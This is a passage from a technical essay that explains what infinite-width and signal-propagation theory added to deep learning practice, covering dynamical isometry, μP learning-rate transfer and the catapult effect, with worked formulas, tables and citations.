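Setting χ = 1 keeps gradients stable only on average. A network's Jacobian is the table of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. The Jacobian's singular values measure how much the network stretches small input changes in different directions. In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017), Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli calculated the whole distribution of these values for wide networks.

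They found that ReLU networks always distort some directions badly. Even with orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, the largest squared singular value of a critical ReLU network with L layers is about 2.7L. At 200 layers, the network therefore stretches some changes about 23-fold and almost erases others. A tanh network with small orthogonal weights can keep all its singular values close to 1, a property called dynamical isometry, because tanh is nearly a straight line around zero.

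Pennington and colleagues predicted that orthogonal weights would speed up training considerably in tanh networks with small weights, but make little difference in tanh networks with large weights or in ReLU networks. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks 200 layers deep and 400 neurons wide, using four optimizers and averaging over 30 random starts. The prediction held in every case, and the best tanh networks learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. The theory explains why earlier experiments with orthogonal weights had given mixed results.

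Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the theory to convolutional networks, which slide small filters of weights across an image. They reused the factor 6 from the earlier experiments, and 6ξ again matched the limit of trainability, this time for networks of up to 600 layers. Their new theoretical result was that even on the critical line, patterns that vary across the image fade with depth unless only the central weight of each filter starts with a nonzero value. They combined this rule with orthogonal weights and called the result Delta-Orthogonal initialization.

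Xiao and colleagues used this method to train a 10,000-layer tanh network without batch normalization or skip connections. It reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. Both the orthogonal weights and the uneven spread of variance within each filter mattered. A 4,000-layer network with orthogonal weights reached 95% on MNIST after about 7 passes through the data, while one with Gaussian weights of the same variance was still below 60% after about 60 passes. With orthogonal weights but variance spread evenly over each filter, a 2,048-layer network reached only about 70% on CIFAR-10.

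This too is a strong advance prediction, since engineers considered plain networks of even moderate depth almost impossible to train. It was less useful than it sounds because accuracy stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers, and a 50-layer network that processed the images at a higher resolution reached 89.9%. Xiao and colleagues concluded that skip connections and batch normalization probably improve networks' performance as well as making them easier to train.

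### What the theory added to the engineers' remedies

For a ReLU network, χ = σ_w²/2, because the slope of a ReLU is 1 for half of its inputs and 0 for the rest. The critical value is therefore σ_w² = 2, which is He initialization. The theory was not built to fit this rule, but the match is weak evidence for the theory because the inventors of He initialization had also calculated how variance changes from layer to layer. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) presents Xavier and He initialization as practical consequences of signal propagation theory, but both came before Poole and colleagues' work.

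The theory's real addition was the correlation between inputs. Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022), in *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, give the formula for a ReLU network with He initialization:

c_next = c + (√(1 − c²) − c arccos c)/π

Two unrelated inputs start at c = 0. Applying the formula repeatedly gives 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after one, two and three layers, and about 0.99 after 50. The signal keeps its size throughout, but the two inputs become almost indistinguishable.

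The same calculation suggests why skip connections help. If a block adds its input with weight w and its new computation with weight √(1 − w²), the correlation c between two inputs becomes w²c + (1 − w²)c_new, where c_new is the correlation the new computation alone would give. With w = 0.9, one ReLU layer raises the correlation of two unrelated inputs from 0 to 0.06 instead of 0.32.

If this were the only reason ResNets work, engineers could drop skip connections and batch normalization and control the correlations directly. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*. Their method, Deep Kernel Shaping, shifts and rescales each layer's activation function φ to keep the correlations under control throughout the network. They tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs,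 and tuned the learning rate automatically for every method for a fair comparison. With K-FAC, an optimizer that uses estimates of the loss's curvature, plain 101-layer networks trained as fast as ResNets. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain networks trained more slowly than ResNets, and with both optimizers they did worse on new images.

Zhang and colleagues narrowed the gap in accuracy. They used leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a constant instead of replacing them with zero. They chose the constant so that unrelated inputs would reach a correlation of about 0.9 at the end of the network, whatever its depth. The table gives their ImageNet accuracies, in percent, after 90 passes through the data.

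| Network | 50 layers, SGD | 101 layers, SGD | 50 layers, K-FAC | 101 layers, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU, edge of chaos | 63.7 | 41.6 | 72.6 | 71.8 |
| Plain, tailored leaky ReLU | 71.0 | 70.0 | 74.6 | 74.2 |
| ResNet | 76.3 | 77.9 | 76.4 | 77.8 |

After 180 passes with K-FAC, the plain 50-layer network came within 0.6 points of the ResNet. So correlations at the start of training explain much of the difference between plain networks and ResNets, but not all of it, since plain networks with well-behaved correlations still fall clearly behind under SGD. Martens and colleagues suggest that normalization may also help optimization in ways unrelated to the initial state. The theory is therefore a use-novel but incomplete success in explaining why the engineers' remedies work.

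### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, process text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Their attention layers update each token's representation with a weighted average across tokens, and repeated averaging makes the representations more alike. If each of two tokens takes three quarters of its new value from itself and one quarter from the other, the difference between them halves at every layer and falls to about a thousandth of its original size after ten layers. In 2021 researchers showed that token representations quickly become alike in deep transformers without skip connections, and named this rank collapse. Transformers had used skip connections since 2017, so the theory again explained a remedy engineers were already using.

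In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023), He, Martens and colleagues used the theory to choose initial attention weights that keep tokens distinct at any depth, with nearby tokens more alike than distant ones. The resulting deep transformers were the first to train successfully without skip connections or normalization, but they needed about five times as many training steps to match standard ones. With skip connections restored, transformers without normalization trained at normal speed.

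*Transformers Get Stable* (2024) suggests that rank collapse may be less of a problem in ordinary practice. Without dropout, the tokens of an untrained transformer became almost identical after 12 layers. With Xavier initialization and 10% dropout, the theory predicts no collapse, and experiments confirmed this. Dropout keeps the tokens distinct here, although it limits the depth of plain networks.

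*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) is closest in approach to the work of Schoenholz and colleagues. It adds a second failure mode, entropy collapse, in which each token attends to very few others. It uses the theory to map which initial settings should make a 60-layer version of the language model BERT trainable. As predicted, networks that started in either of the two collapsed regions failed to train.

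### Did practice change?

Signal propagation theory made strong advance predictions for plain networks. It gave the depth limit, the effect of dropout and a recipe for training 10,000 layers before anyone had seen them in practice. But few engineers wanted plain networks. In 2021, Martens and colleagues still described the standard approach as ResNets or transformers with normalization, trained with ordinary optimizers, and in 2023 He and colleagues wrote that practice had advanced largely independently of theory. The critics are mostly right that theory didn't tell engineers how to train very deep networks, because engineers had found workable methods before the theory existed.

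The theory has had more influence on how researchers modify standard networks. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) cites a series of architectures that researchers used the theory to simplify or scale up. One recurring change is to shrink the output of each block before adding it to the skip connection, which has much of the same effect as normalization. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a 50-layer ResNet with this change and no batch normalization came within 0.5 points of the standard version, and matched it when given tailored leaky ReLUs. Greg Yang and others later built on the same layer-by-layer calculations to develop μP.

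## Has infinite-width theory changed how large models are trained?

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose before training starts. They usually find a good value by training a network many times at different rates, which is far too expensive for the largest language models. Tuning a small model and copying its learning rate to a large one can fail because the best rate depends on width. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the best rate shifted by about a factor of ten between width 256 and width 8,192. The widest network did very badly at the narrowest one's best rate.

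They then scaled the same networks by the rules of μP, the maximal update parametrization, and this time the best learning rate at width 128 was also the best at width 8,192. Researchers call this learning-rate transfer.

### Deriving the rules from one layer

For a hidden layer y = Wx with n inputs of order 1 and n outputs, μP requires both the outputs and their change at each training step to stay of order 1, however large n is.

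Xavier and He initialization already keep the outputs from growing with the width n. Each output is a sum of n terms Wᵢⱼxⱼ with random signs, so its typical size would grow as √n, but initial weights with a variance of about 1/n cancel that growth.

The change in the outputs depends on the optimizer. Most developers of language models use Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so that every weight moves by about η per step. The gradient for Wᵢⱼ is gᵢxⱼ, where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output i. On the example that produced this gradient, the step changes the output by

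Δyᵢ ≈ −η × sign(gᵢ) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

All n terms now have the same sign, so the sum grows as n instead of √n. To keep Δyᵢ at order 1, η has to shrink as 1/n.

The embedding layer, which stores n numbers for each token, can instead keep the same learning rate at every width. Looking up a token involves no sum over n, so each of the token's numbers moves by just η.

Suppose the best learning rate at width 256 is 0.01, and we want to train a model of width 4,096, which is 16 times wider. The table gives the rules and the resulting rates.

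| Layer | Initial variance | Adam learning rate | Rate at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Constant | Constant | 0.01 |
| Hidden matrices | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n | 0.000625 |
| Output | Proportional to 1/n² | Proportional to 1/n | 0.000625 |

Engineers normally use one learning rate for the whole network. At 0.01, each step would change the hidden layers' outputs 16 times as much as in the small model, and at 0.000625, the embeddings would learn 16 times too slowly. Yang and colleagues found the same problem in transformers: after a few steps of Adam, the changes in the outputs and attention scores grew with width, while the embeddings changed by the same amount at every width. No single rate suits both the hidden layers and the embeddings, which is why their widest μP transformer also beat a standard transformer of the same width trained at its best single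 rate.

μP also changes attention. A transformer computes each attention score by multiplying two lists of d numbers, a query and a key, and adding up the products. Standard transformers divide the sum by √d, which is right if queries and keys are unrelated. Training makes them correlated, so the sum grows as d, and μP divides by d.

### Where μP came from

Greg Yang reached these rules less directly. From 2019 he published papers on Tensor Programs, a mathematical framework for finding the infinite-width limit of almost any architecture. The early papers showed that many kinds of wide networks start out as Gaussian processes and have a neural tangent kernel. In 2020 Yang and Edward Hu, who were trying to understand feature learning, classified the ways of scaling initial weights and learning rates with width as lazy or rich. μP was the scaling in which every layer learns as much as it can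 without the network becoming unstable. Microsoft's post *µTransfer* also places the theory before the practical tests with OpenAI, so the theory predicted learning-rate transfer under μP in advance.

*Tensor Programs V* explains the reasoning with an analogy. Suppose we want the number c that minimizes the average of a function f(c(x₁ + … + xₙ)), where the xᵢ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum grows as √n, so the best c for 100 terms is about ten times too large for 10,000. If we write c = α/√n, then by the central limit theorem the average approaches that of f(αz), where z is a standard Gaussian. That limit doesn't depend on n, so the best α for 100 terms is nearly the best for 10,000. μP rescales the learning rate so that it plays the role of α.

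The analogy does not explain why the best learning rate stops changing at a much smaller width than the loss does. Yang and colleagues pointed this out themselves and could not explain it either. The small model must be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's, but if its loss matched as well, nobody would need the large model.

### The tests of 2022

The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Yang and colleagues cut the width to 256, which left about 40 million parameters, and trained this small model 467 times with randomly chosen hyperparameters. They used 4 billion tokens for 350 of the runs and 16 billion for the other 117. The cost of training is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and the full model trained on 300 billion tokens, so the search cost

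40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

of a full training run, which they round up to 7%.

The resulting model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original hyperparameters, and did about as well on most tasks as the published GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters. But the paper reports two flaws in the comparison. The new model used relative attention, which accounts for the distance between tokens, while the rerun mistakenly used absolute positions. The new model also had to train with 32-bit numbers because it kept diverging with the 16-bit numbers used in the rerun. The test therefore shows that a search that takes little compute can find good settings for a model 168 times larger, but not how much of the improvement came from those settings.

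A smaller experiment on German-to-English translation gives cleaner evidence. Yang and colleagues compared two searches that used the same amount of computation. One tried 5 settings directly on a 40-million-parameter transformer, and the other tried 64 on a version a quarter as wide and transferred the best to the full-size model using μP. Over 25 repetitions of each search, the median BLEU score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 without it. The gap was larger at the 25th percentile, 35.27 against 33.62. When they copied settings from the narrow model without μP's scaling rules, training diverged, so the rules were what made transfer work here, as the theory predicted.

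The method has also helped with debugging. In a separate project, a language model with 6 billion parameters repeatedly diverged in the middle of training. The researchers applied the transfer in reverse, giving equivalent settings to a model with 100 million parameters, which also diverged. They then solved the problem by retuning the small model.

Lingle's extensive experiments of 2025 also found that transfer works, but that it is sensitive to details of the architecture, according to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory. Yang and colleagues did not expect transfer for settings that prevent overfitting, such as dropout, because the best values depend on the amount of data as well as on width. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a particle physics study, uses μP to choose learning rates but leaves it out of its experiments on regularization for this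 reason.

### Who uses μP?

In *Weight Decay May Matter More Than µP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) call μP a cornerstone of efficient training at scale. The table divides the developers they list into those who have published their recipes and those whose use of μP they infer.

| Model | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT (2023), MiniCPM (2024), Falcon-H1 (2025), Cohere's Command A (2025) | Published recipes that use variants of μP | Disclosed |
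| Meta's Llama 4 | Meta used an internal technique called MetaP | Inferred |
| xAI's Grok-2 | Its configuration files suggest μP | Inferred |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | Its technical report cites *Tensor Programs V* | Inferred |

A citation is normally weak evidence of use, but five of the ten authors on the conference version of *Tensor Programs V* worked at OpenAI, and they had already tried the method on GPT-3. OpenAI probably at least considered it for GPT-4.

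Developers were still publishing training recipes that use μP in 2026. For its video model, the *Summer-22B* team (2026) transferred tuned hyperparameters with little adjustment from models with 30 million parameters to models with 1 billion, and from runs of 1,000 steps to runs of 100,000. *GQA-µP* (Chickering, Wang et al., 2026) reports that developers have used direct transfer for models of at least 13 billion parameters.

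Chickering and colleagues also show why the rules need updating as architectures change. Many recent models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, use grouped-query attention, in which r query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. These models pass the usual check under the original μP, since activations neither grow nor shrink with width over the first few steps, but the best learning rate still shifts when r changes. The corrected rule multiplies the learning rate for the key and value matrices by (1 + √r)/2, so with r = 4 their rate is 1.5 times that of the other hidden matrices. Even with this correction, transfer between different values of r was noisy, and Chickering and colleagues advise caution.

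### Adding depth

Developers make models deeper as well as wider, and the original μP has no rule for depth. In a residual network with L blocks, we can write each block's contribution as

new value = old value + L^(−α) × block(old value)

The theories leave a choice of α between 1/2 and 1 in the multiplier 1/L^α, which scales each block's output. If the blocks' outputs are random and unrelated, their sum grows as √L, so α = 1/2 is enough to keep it steady. But training pushes all the blocks in a common direction, so their changes add up as L, and each block can contribute only about 1/L to the total change. With α = 1/2, a block's output before scaling can therefore change by only 1/√L, which makes each block nearly lazy in a very deep network. With α = 1, it can change by order 1.

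Theorists disagreed about which value of α to use. Yang and colleagues argued in 2023 that 1/2 worked best in practice and that no value would give true transfer across depth, while Blake Bordelon and others found that 1 allowed better learning in very deep networks. In *Don't be lazy* (2025), Dey, Zhang and colleagues tested both values on language models with 2 to 128 layers and found that only α = 1 kept the best learning rate stable as depth changed. The resulting rules, which they named CompleteP, also cover weight decay and the learning rates of normalization layers.

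At 1.9 billion parameters, models trained with CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than models trained with μP to reach the same loss when each had its best shape, and 34.4% less at 179 layers. The results also cast doubt on a design rule that many developers have followed since 2020, which is to make models about 100 times as wide as they are deep. The rule came from experiments that used standard scaling, which Dey and colleagues point out handicaps deep models by giving them the wrong learning rates. With CompleteP, models only ten times as wide as they are deep came close to the best loss.

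Researchers derived the candidates here from theory but needed experiments to choose between them. Still, engineers adjusting one hyperparameter at a time would have had little reason to try α = 1 throughout a network, with matching changes to several other settings. Several theorists who developed these limits worked on the paper with engineers from Cerebras, an AI chip company.

### Is μP the only scaling that works?

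*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) calls μP a "notable achievement" of deep learning theory. The achievement is smaller, though, because μP does not seem to work for the reasons the theory gives. *Tensor Programs V* argued that μP should be the only parametrization that lets hyperparameters transfer across width, because other scalings either stop learning features or leave some weights at their starting values.

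*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) showed that hyperparameter transfer does not require μP. The study trained tens of thousands of language models, of up to 26.8 billion parameters, with three optimizers and four parametrizations. All four parametrizations allowed transfer once each type of layer had its own learning-rate rule. The best combination for Adam outperformed μP. It used the standard parametrization with a constant learning rate for the embedding layer and a rate proportional to 1/n, where n is the width, for the hidden and output layers.

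Everett and colleagues showed that not all of μP is necessary, so the claim of uniqueness was a failed prediction. Their best-performing combination still uses the same learning rates as μP in each layer, but its initial weights and multipliers differ.

They also questioned the 1/n rule's assumption that the update lines up fully with the layer's inputs, so that n terms add with the same sign. If the two were unrelated, the terms would partly cancel, their sum would grow only as √n, and the learning rate could fall as 1/√n. In the example above, the hidden matrices would then train at 0.0025 instead of 0.000625. Everett and colleagues found that the alignment was between these extremes and changed during training. In many settings, earlier theory had ruled out the exponents that worked best.

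### What weight decay does

Kosson and colleagues followed the alignment through whole training runs. They start from an identity:

relative change in outputs = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

The alignment ratio compares how strongly the update acts on the layer's inputs with how strongly the existing weights do. At the start of training, the weights are random but the update is not, so μP assumes the ratio is proportional to √n. A layer 16 times wider then has a ratio 4 times larger, so its relative weight changes should be 4 times smaller. μP achieves this by dividing the learning rate by 16 and the initial weights by 4.

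When Kosson and colleagues measured the ratio in language models with the Llama architecture, it soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, wide networks should have had the same relative weight changes as narrow ones, but μP made them too small.

They trace much of the problem to batch size. In a simplified model with one neuron, n inputs and a batch of B unrelated examples, the output for an example changes because of its own gradient and those of the other B − 1 examples. Each of the others has an effect smaller by a factor of about √n, but their combined effect grows as √B, so it dominates when B is much larger than n. In the experiments, a batch held 1,048,576 tokens and no layer had more than 6,144 inputs, which makes the combined effect about √(1,048,576/6,144) ≈ 13 times as large as the example's own. The infinite-width limit describes the opposite case, in which the width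 is far larger than the batch.

Kosson and colleagues attribute transfer to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In standard implementations, AdamW (Adam with weight decay) multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. After a while the shrinkage balances the growth from gradient steps, and the relative change in the weights per step settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ).

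If an engineer divides the learning rate η by 16 and leaves the weight decay λ alone, the relative changes fall by a factor of 4, as μP prescribes. With "independent" weight decay, the engineer also multiplies λ by 16, which keeps the product ηλ, and therefore the relative changes, the same. Several groups had already noticed that μP transfers well only with independent weight decay. Kosson and colleagues confirmed this for models of up to 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens. They attribute it to independent weight decay gradually cancelling μP's scaling of the hidden layers.

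On this account, the 1/n rule matters only early in training, when it makes the updates of wide networks smaller. This is much like learning-rate warmup, in which engineers raise the rate gradually over the first steps. To test this, Kosson and colleagues removed the 1/n rule and added an exponential warmup that started at 1/16 of the full rate. The best learning rate again transferred well, although μP was still slightly more stable at high rates. An ordinary linear warmup was not an adequate replacement, even when it lasted half the run.

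This is strong evidence against the original explanation, because the measurements contradict one of its assumptions and the replacement experiment reproduces most of the benefit. The recipe is still useful, and Kosson and colleagues recommend it.

### The importance of the embedding layer

Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, asked which parts of μP engineers actually need. They compared it with a standard parametrization that applies a 1/n rate to every layer. The two then differ in four ways:

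- the embedding's learning rate
- the learning rate of the normalization layers
- the initial size of the output weights
- the division of attention scores by d or √d

Switching each of these on or off gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Kalra and Barkeshli trained GPT-style models with widths from 128 to 2,048 and up to about 1 billion parameters. They scored each combination on how well a smooth formula fitted the losses, how much a wrong learning rate would raise the loss at large widths, and how low the loss would eventually go.

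The standard parametrization did nearly as well as μP on cost and final loss, but its losses were noisier, with about three times the fitting error, because training was unstable near the best learning rate. Keeping the embedding's learning rate constant across widths was enough for the standard parametrization to match μP on all three scores, and lowering that rate in μP produced the same instabilities. In the example with width 4,096, nearly all of μP's advantage would come from training the embedding at a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.000625.

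Lowering the embedding's learning rate early in a μP run left the final loss 0.1 to 0.2 higher, while raising it early in a standard run stopped the instability. Nobody has explained why a layer that learns too slowly should destabilize the others.

Kosson and colleagues seem to credit weight decay and Kalra and Barkeshli the embedding, partly because their experiments tested different things. Kalra and Barkeshli used the 1/n rule for hidden layers and independent weight decay in every combination, so their results cannot show whether either is necessary. Kosson and colleagues varied both and kept the embedding's learning rate constant. The two papers do disagree somewhat, since Kalra and Barkeshli found combinations that transferred reliably with no weight decay. Kosson and colleagues offer a partial explanation: without decay the weights keep growing, which also evens out the relative changes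 between widths.

Kalra and Barkeshli's evidence is more limited than their conclusion that most of μP is unnecessary. They trained each configuration once, on a single dataset, and some of the changes interacted. For example, dividing attention scores by d made the standard parametrization less robust, but μP became less robust without that division.

### Why does the best rate settle before the loss?

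Other theorists have tried to explain transfer in networks of finite width. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes two of these results. In 2024 Lorenzo Noci and colleagues found that under μP the sharpness, or maximum curvature of the loss, stays consistent across widths. Sharpness limits how high the learning rate can go before training becomes unstable, so that limit should stay consistent too. In 2026 Soufiane Hayou gave the first formal proof of transfer across width, but it covers linear networks, which have no nonlinear function φ and are much simpler than transformers.

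In 2025, Nikhil Ghosh and colleagues worked on the question *Tensor Programs V* left open. Their condition is easy to follow using Kalra and Barkeshli's framework.

1. Suppose the lowest loss at width n exceeds its infinite-width value by about n^(−a), while the logarithm of the best learning rate is off by about n^(−b).
2. Near its lowest point, the curve of loss against log learning rate is roughly a parabola. An error of n^(−b) in the rate therefore costs about (n^(−b))² = n^(−2b) in loss.
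3. If the curvature of the parabola does not change with width, transfer is "fast" when a ≤ 2b, because the cost of a slightly wrong rate then shrinks at least as quickly as the remaining gap in the loss.

For example, suppose a and b are both 1/2, and ignore the constants. At width 256 the loss is still 1/16 above its limit, but the error in the learning rate raises the loss by only about 1/256. A small model can therefore be used to find a good learning rate for a large model, even though it performs worse than the large model.

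The condition specifies when transfer is worthwhile but doesn't explain why real networks meet it, since Kalra and Barkeshli had to measure the exponents. They found that μP met their version of the condition by a wide margin, but so did the standard parametrization. μP's margin also shrank in a more realistic setting. When they increased the training data in proportion to the number of parameters, as developers often do, and used strong weight decay, most parametrizations ended up near the boundary. Scaling the data this way makes the number of training steps grow roughly as n², whereas the theory holds it fixed while n goes to infinity.

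### Fitting a formula instead

Engineers can also do without theory, measure the best learning rate at several small sizes and extrapolate. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared this with transfer on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They trained four models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and fitted

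best learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Ten times as many parameters lower the best rate by about 40%, and ten times as much data lowers it by about 55%.

They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the fitted rate and once with transfer from a 2-billion-parameter model. The fitted rate did better at both sizes. After a final phase on higher-quality data, the 4-billion-parameter model was tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and scored 43.5% with the fitted rate and 42.2% with transfer. On CMMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, it scored 42.8% and 40.6%.

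Zhou and colleagues also searched for separate learning rates for the embedding, hidden, output and routing weights, and gained almost nothing. They argue that newer architectures have removed the problem that μP solves. Their models use QK-Norm, which normalizes queries and keys before computing attention scores. With QK-Norm, the scores did not blow up with width even under the standard parametrization. When they left QK-Norm out of the calculation, the growth with width that *Tensor Programs V* had described came back.

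This is the most serious practical challenge to μP, but it is a single comparison. The transfer method combined rules for width, depth, weight decay and training length from several papers, and a fault in any of them would have worsened its results. Zhou and colleagues studied only mixture-of-experts models, kept the learning rate constant for most of training, and did not test how far either method extrapolates. Their finding about separate learning rates also conflicts with the findings of Everett and colleagues and of Kalra and Barkeshli. QK-Norm may explain the conflict, but it mainly concerns attention, and nobody has shown that it makes a slow-learning embedding harmless.

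### Would a simpler method have given the same rules?

A sceptic could say that μP owes little to infinite-width theory, since the derivation from one layer needs only that a sum of n terms of the same sign grows roughly in proportion to n. *Tensor Programs V* itself illustrates the problem with a linear toy network that has one input and one output. For input x, the output is (v·u)x, where u and v are lists of n weights. One step of gradient descent adds a multiple of u to v, so the new output contains a multiple of u·u, which grows in proportion to n.

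In 2023 Yang and others derived the rules from the condition that each weight matrix and its updates should stretch input vectors by at most about √(number of outputs / number of inputs). For an n × n matrix this limit is 1. An Adam update with entries of ±η in the sign pattern described earlier stretches some input by a factor of ηn, so η must be proportional to 1/n. Chickering and colleagues used a version of this condition to derive the rules for grouped-query attention and to recover CompleteP's rule for depth.

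So a toy model does give the main rules, but these short arguments came after the long one, and earlier attempts to find a width rule had not led to μP. *Tensor Programs V* describes a 2019 study in which Daniel Park and colleagues measured how the best ratio of learning rate to batch size changes with width under stochastic gradient descent. They found that the ratio stayed constant in standard networks without batch normalization, but this rule failed in networks with normalization. Engineers of the translation library fairseq had also already scaled its embedding layer as μP requires, without a general rule to explain why.

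A fitted formula would not have given the same rules. The formula of Zhou and colleagues sets one learning rate for the whole network, and an engineer who fits such a formula to standard models has no reason to suspect that the embedding needs its own rate. Fitting a separate formula for each layer would reveal this, but would require many more training runs. Everett and colleagues add that a mismatch between layers can go unnoticed in small models and appear only past a certain size, which is a problem if the budget allows only one attempt. They recommend taking the exponent from theory, such as −1 for hidden layers, and using experiments on small models to find the constant in front of it.

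Researchers who were studying infinite networks for their own sake found the rules for setting learning rates layer by layer, and developers changed how they train large models because of those rules. Someone else would probably have found them eventually, because the problem was expensive and the algebra is easy.

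## What did large learning rates reveal about the theory?

μP tells engineers how to change the learning rate when they widen a network, but not how high the rate can go in the first place. Classical optimization theory and the theory of the kernel limit give the same answer to that question: the curvature of the loss sets a maximum, and training diverges above it. In 2020 one group of researchers derived from a small model that wide networks can survive rates above this maximum. A year later another group found that ordinary networks spend most of their training right at the limit, which the theory had given no reason to expect.

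### Why gradient descent should diverge

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pair of weights. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. The sharpness S is the largest eigenvalue.

Suppose the loss along one direction is the parabola ½Sx², where x is the distance from the minimum. The gradient is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

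x ← x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and S = 150, each step multiplies the weight x by −0.5, so x overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it every time. If S = 200, the factor is −1, and x jumps back and forth between two points forever. If S = 210, the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is about 117 times as large as at the start. The threshold is S = 2/η, which is 200 here. On a quadratic loss with many directions, gradient descent moves along each eigenvector of the Hessian independently, so training diverges as soon as the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η.

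If the curvature never exceeds S, one step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)(2 − ηS) times the squared length of the gradient. This guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/S and vanishes at η = 2/S, so textbooks usually recommend aiming for a learning rate of 1/S and staying below 2/S.

The advice would be easy to follow in the kernel limit, where the network is linear in its weights. The squared loss is then quadratic, so its Hessian never changes. The Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues are those of the NTK on the training inputs. An engineer could measure the sharpness once, before training, and know the highest safe learning rate for the whole run.

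### The catapult

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, pointed out that engineers often train finite networks at rates that would make their infinite-width counterparts diverge. To find out how the finite networks survive, they studied a two-layer network without a nonlinearity, trained on the single input x = 1 with the correct answer 0. Its output is f = u·v/√n, where u and v each list n weights, and the loss is f²/2. One step of gradient descent gives

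u′ = u − (ηf/√n)v and v′ = v − (ηf/√n)u

The NTK of this network is a single number, λ = (|u|² + |v|²)/n, which serves as the measure of curvature. Multiplying out u′·v′ and |u′|² + |v′|² gives two exact equations:

f′ = f(1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)

λ′ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

If the width n goes to infinity while f stays fixed, the terms divided by n disappear. The curvature λ is then constant, f is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step, and training diverges once ηλ exceeds 2. At finite width, however, a diverging f eventually grows until f²/n is no longer negligible. As long as ηλ is below 4, the growing error then reduces λ, which flattens the loss until training is stable again.

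The table follows the equations from n = 100, η = 1, λ = 2.5 and f = 1. The threshold for λ is 2.

| Step | Output f | Curvature λ | Loss f²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.49 | 2.49 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 2.18 | 2.45 | 2.38 |
| 3 | −3.06 | 2.38 | 4.68 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 2.23 | 7.72 |
| 5 | −4.21 | 1.95 | 8.86 |
| 8 | 0.48 | 1.27 | 0.12 |

The loss grows almost 18-fold in five steps. By then the curvature λ has fallen below 2, and the loss drops sharply while λ settles near 1.26. Lewkowycz and colleagues called this the catapult effect because training is thrown out of a steep region and lands in a flatter one.

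Greater width delays the catapult only slightly. The output has to grow to about √n before the curvature changes much, and at first it grows by a factor of ηλ − 1 per step, so the number of steps is roughly ln(√n)/ln(ηλ − 1). With ηλ = 2.5, that is about 6 steps for 100 neurons and 17 for a million. The catapult does not appear in the usual infinite-width limit because that limit fixes the number of steps before taking n to infinity. If the number of steps grows as log n, the catapult still occurs in the limit.

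With λ₀ for the curvature at initialization, the model predicts three phases:

- Below η = 2/λ₀, the curvature stays constant and training is lazy.
- Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the loss first rises, the curvature drops below 2/η, and training then converges.
- Above 4/λ₀, the curvature and the error grow together, and training diverges.

### Did real networks behave like the model?

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested these predictions on much more complicated networks, all trained with the squared loss. Among them were a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, and a wide residual network (Wide ResNet), trained on CIFAR-10. Their critical rates 2/λ₀ were 6.25 and 0.18, about 35 times apart, and both networks' behaviour changed near the predicted rate. Below it, the curvature barely changed early in training. Above it, the loss rose and fell again in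 fewer than ten steps, and the curvature ended below 2/η, although in the Wide ResNet the curvature first increased briefly.

The predicted upper limit of 4/λ₀ was wrong for most of these networks. ReLU networks could train at learning rates up to about 12/λ₀, regardless of the rest of their architecture, while a tanh network diverged close to 4/λ₀. Lewkowycz and colleagues replaced the 4 with a constant measured for each nonlinearity. They suspected that ReLUs have another way of reducing curvature, but did not identify it.

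The model also implies that a network becomes lazy again after the catapult. To check this, they trained a network for ten steps at a high learning rate, replaced it with its linearization at that point, and continued training. The linearized network matched the original network's accuracy for learning rates up to about 4/λ₀.

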